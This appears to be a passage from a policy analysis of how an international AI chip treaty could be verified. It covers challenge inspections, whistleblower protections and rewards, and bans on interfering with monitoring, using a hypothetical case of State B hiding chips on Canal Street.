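### Challenge inspections without stated evidence

In a challenge inspection, one party names a site in another party's territory and demands a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members this right and doesn't let the accused refuse. The accuser must supply information about its concern, but the convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues based their rule on this one but would let a single council member block an inspection. State A should ask for the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule instead.

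It could also ask for a rule requiring only an address. The request would then contain nothing that pointed to the trackers or the intercepted messages, but the sales manager would still be one of only 15 people at the distributor who knew the address.

The chemical treaty's timetable for entry would be too slow for chips. A host country can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach its territory before letting them into the site, and State B needs slightly less than that to empty Canal Street. But within 12 hours of their arrival, the host must start recording vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors may check them. Scher and colleagues would also let officials inspect people and vehicles leaving during their 24-hour period. For chips, monitoring the exits quickly probably matters more than entering quickly, because State B would struggle to get 200 lorries past the checks.

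Scher notes that no country has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government determined to cheat. Governments may have held back because they feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or a retaliatory inspection of their own sites.

State B's main objection would be that State A could use inspections to gather unrelated intelligence. If State A didn't have to justify its requests, it could have State B's most interesting laboratories and data centres inspected one after another, and inspectors might pick up details of hardware, customers or military work. This fear is reasonable, given the American antennas hidden in UNSCOM's equipment.

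Several limits on inspections would reduce the risk. Inspectors could answer only one question, such as whether the building contains more undeclared computing power than 16 H100s. The host could cover unrelated equipment and switch off screens, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues would also let both the accuser and the accused approve the inspectors.

But some limits on fishing would expose State A's sources. If State A may make only 20 challenges a year and uses 19 as decoys among the 1,100 buildings, State B would again estimate a 96% chance that State A knew about Canal Street. A fine for every challenge that finds nothing would discourage fishing, but it would also make decoys expensive. State A would do better to rely on the inspectorate's random visits as decoys and save its challenges for buildings it is fairly sure about.

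State A could show its evidence to a judge rather than to State B or to nobody. Scher suggests international search warrants, possibly approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. The judge could read the sales manager's report in private and reject a request made without supporting evidence. State B would complain that the judge heard only one side, and State A would have to trust someone State B had accepted.

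### Protected whistleblowers

The sales manager currently has no legal protection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, anyone who reported concealed chips in good faith, including a supplier's employee, would count as a protected whistleblower. Governments could not dismiss, threaten or prosecute whistleblowers or their families, and would offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect informants in this way.

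A whistleblower still needs a safe way to make contact. Baker and colleagues note that encrypted connections don't help somebody who is on camera or whose computer the government has compromised. They propose that the government regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, whether or not the employee had anything to report. Twenty-minute visits for all 400 of the distributor's staff would take one interviewer 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks.

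State B would then know that 400 people had gone in, but not which of them had talked. An inspection of Canal Street soon afterwards would still point to the same 15 people, because it would reveal what the informant knew.

The inspectors could spread the risk among several sources by showing employees the parts of State B's declaration that relate to their work and asking whether anything is wrong. If several people independently noticed the same missing order, the inspectors wouldn't depend on any one of them. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people involved in AI development, which would leave fewer possible whistleblowers. Having fewer would also make each one easier to identify.

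Rewards might encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues propose paying only when inspectors can independently confirm an allegation, which should discourage invented ones. A large payment can expose the person who receives it, though, as bank deposits helped expose Aldrich Ames. The inspectorate should therefore hold the money until the whistleblower is safely abroad.

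State B would object that its rivals were paying its citizens to betray it, and Scher and colleagues concede that rewards may look that way. It would also worry about its companies' trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, so that employees can tell State B if the inspectors go too far. But State B would then also learn which topics interested the inspectors, so they should ask everyone in the same job the same questions.

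The ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce. State B could charge the sales manager with fraud and deny that the charge had any connection with the report. Under the draft's consensus rule, it could also block a council decision against itself. Asylum is therefore probably the most valuable protection, as long as the manager leaves before the inspectors reach Canal Street. None of these protections would help if the distributor were in a country outside the treaty.

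### Bans on interfering with monitoring

Arms-control treaties refer to satellites, radars and similar systems as "national technical means". In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or impede it by deliberate concealment. They repeated this promise in later treaties, as did the United States and Russia in New START in 2010. The promise protected American photo satellites for six years before the United States publicly admitted, in 1978, that it used them to photograph other countries.

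The INF Treaty also required each side to open the roofs of missile shelters at certain bases within six hours of a request, so that the other side's satellites could see inside. Each side could make up to six requests a year. A chip treaty could similarly require states to leave cooling equipment uncovered, or to let inspectors read the electricity meters of all large buildings.

Scher and colleagues extend the ban on interference to "cyber" and "signals" capabilities, which might cover State A's interception of messages. But State B would never knowingly leave its officials' phones open to a rival, and would argue that it must be free to repair its own security flaws. The clause would also do little for State A, because if State B's officials changed their phones, State A could not complain without revealing that it had been reading their messages.

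Trackers hidden in crates don't fit the clause well either, but open monitoring could replace some of them. Under the draft, a government would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. State B would object to the delay. Smugglers would avoid the system, so State A would still need secret trackers for suspicious shipments.

The ban on concealment is more useful, because State A can invoke it without mentioning a secret source. If State B builds a roof over the cooling plant on Canal Street, State A can support a complaint with commercial satellite images alone. The 1972 treaty left a loophole by not requiring either side to change its existing construction practices. If a new treaty repeated this, State B could say that it always covers its cooling plants. State A could then check that claim by comparing the roof with those at State B's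 declared data centres.
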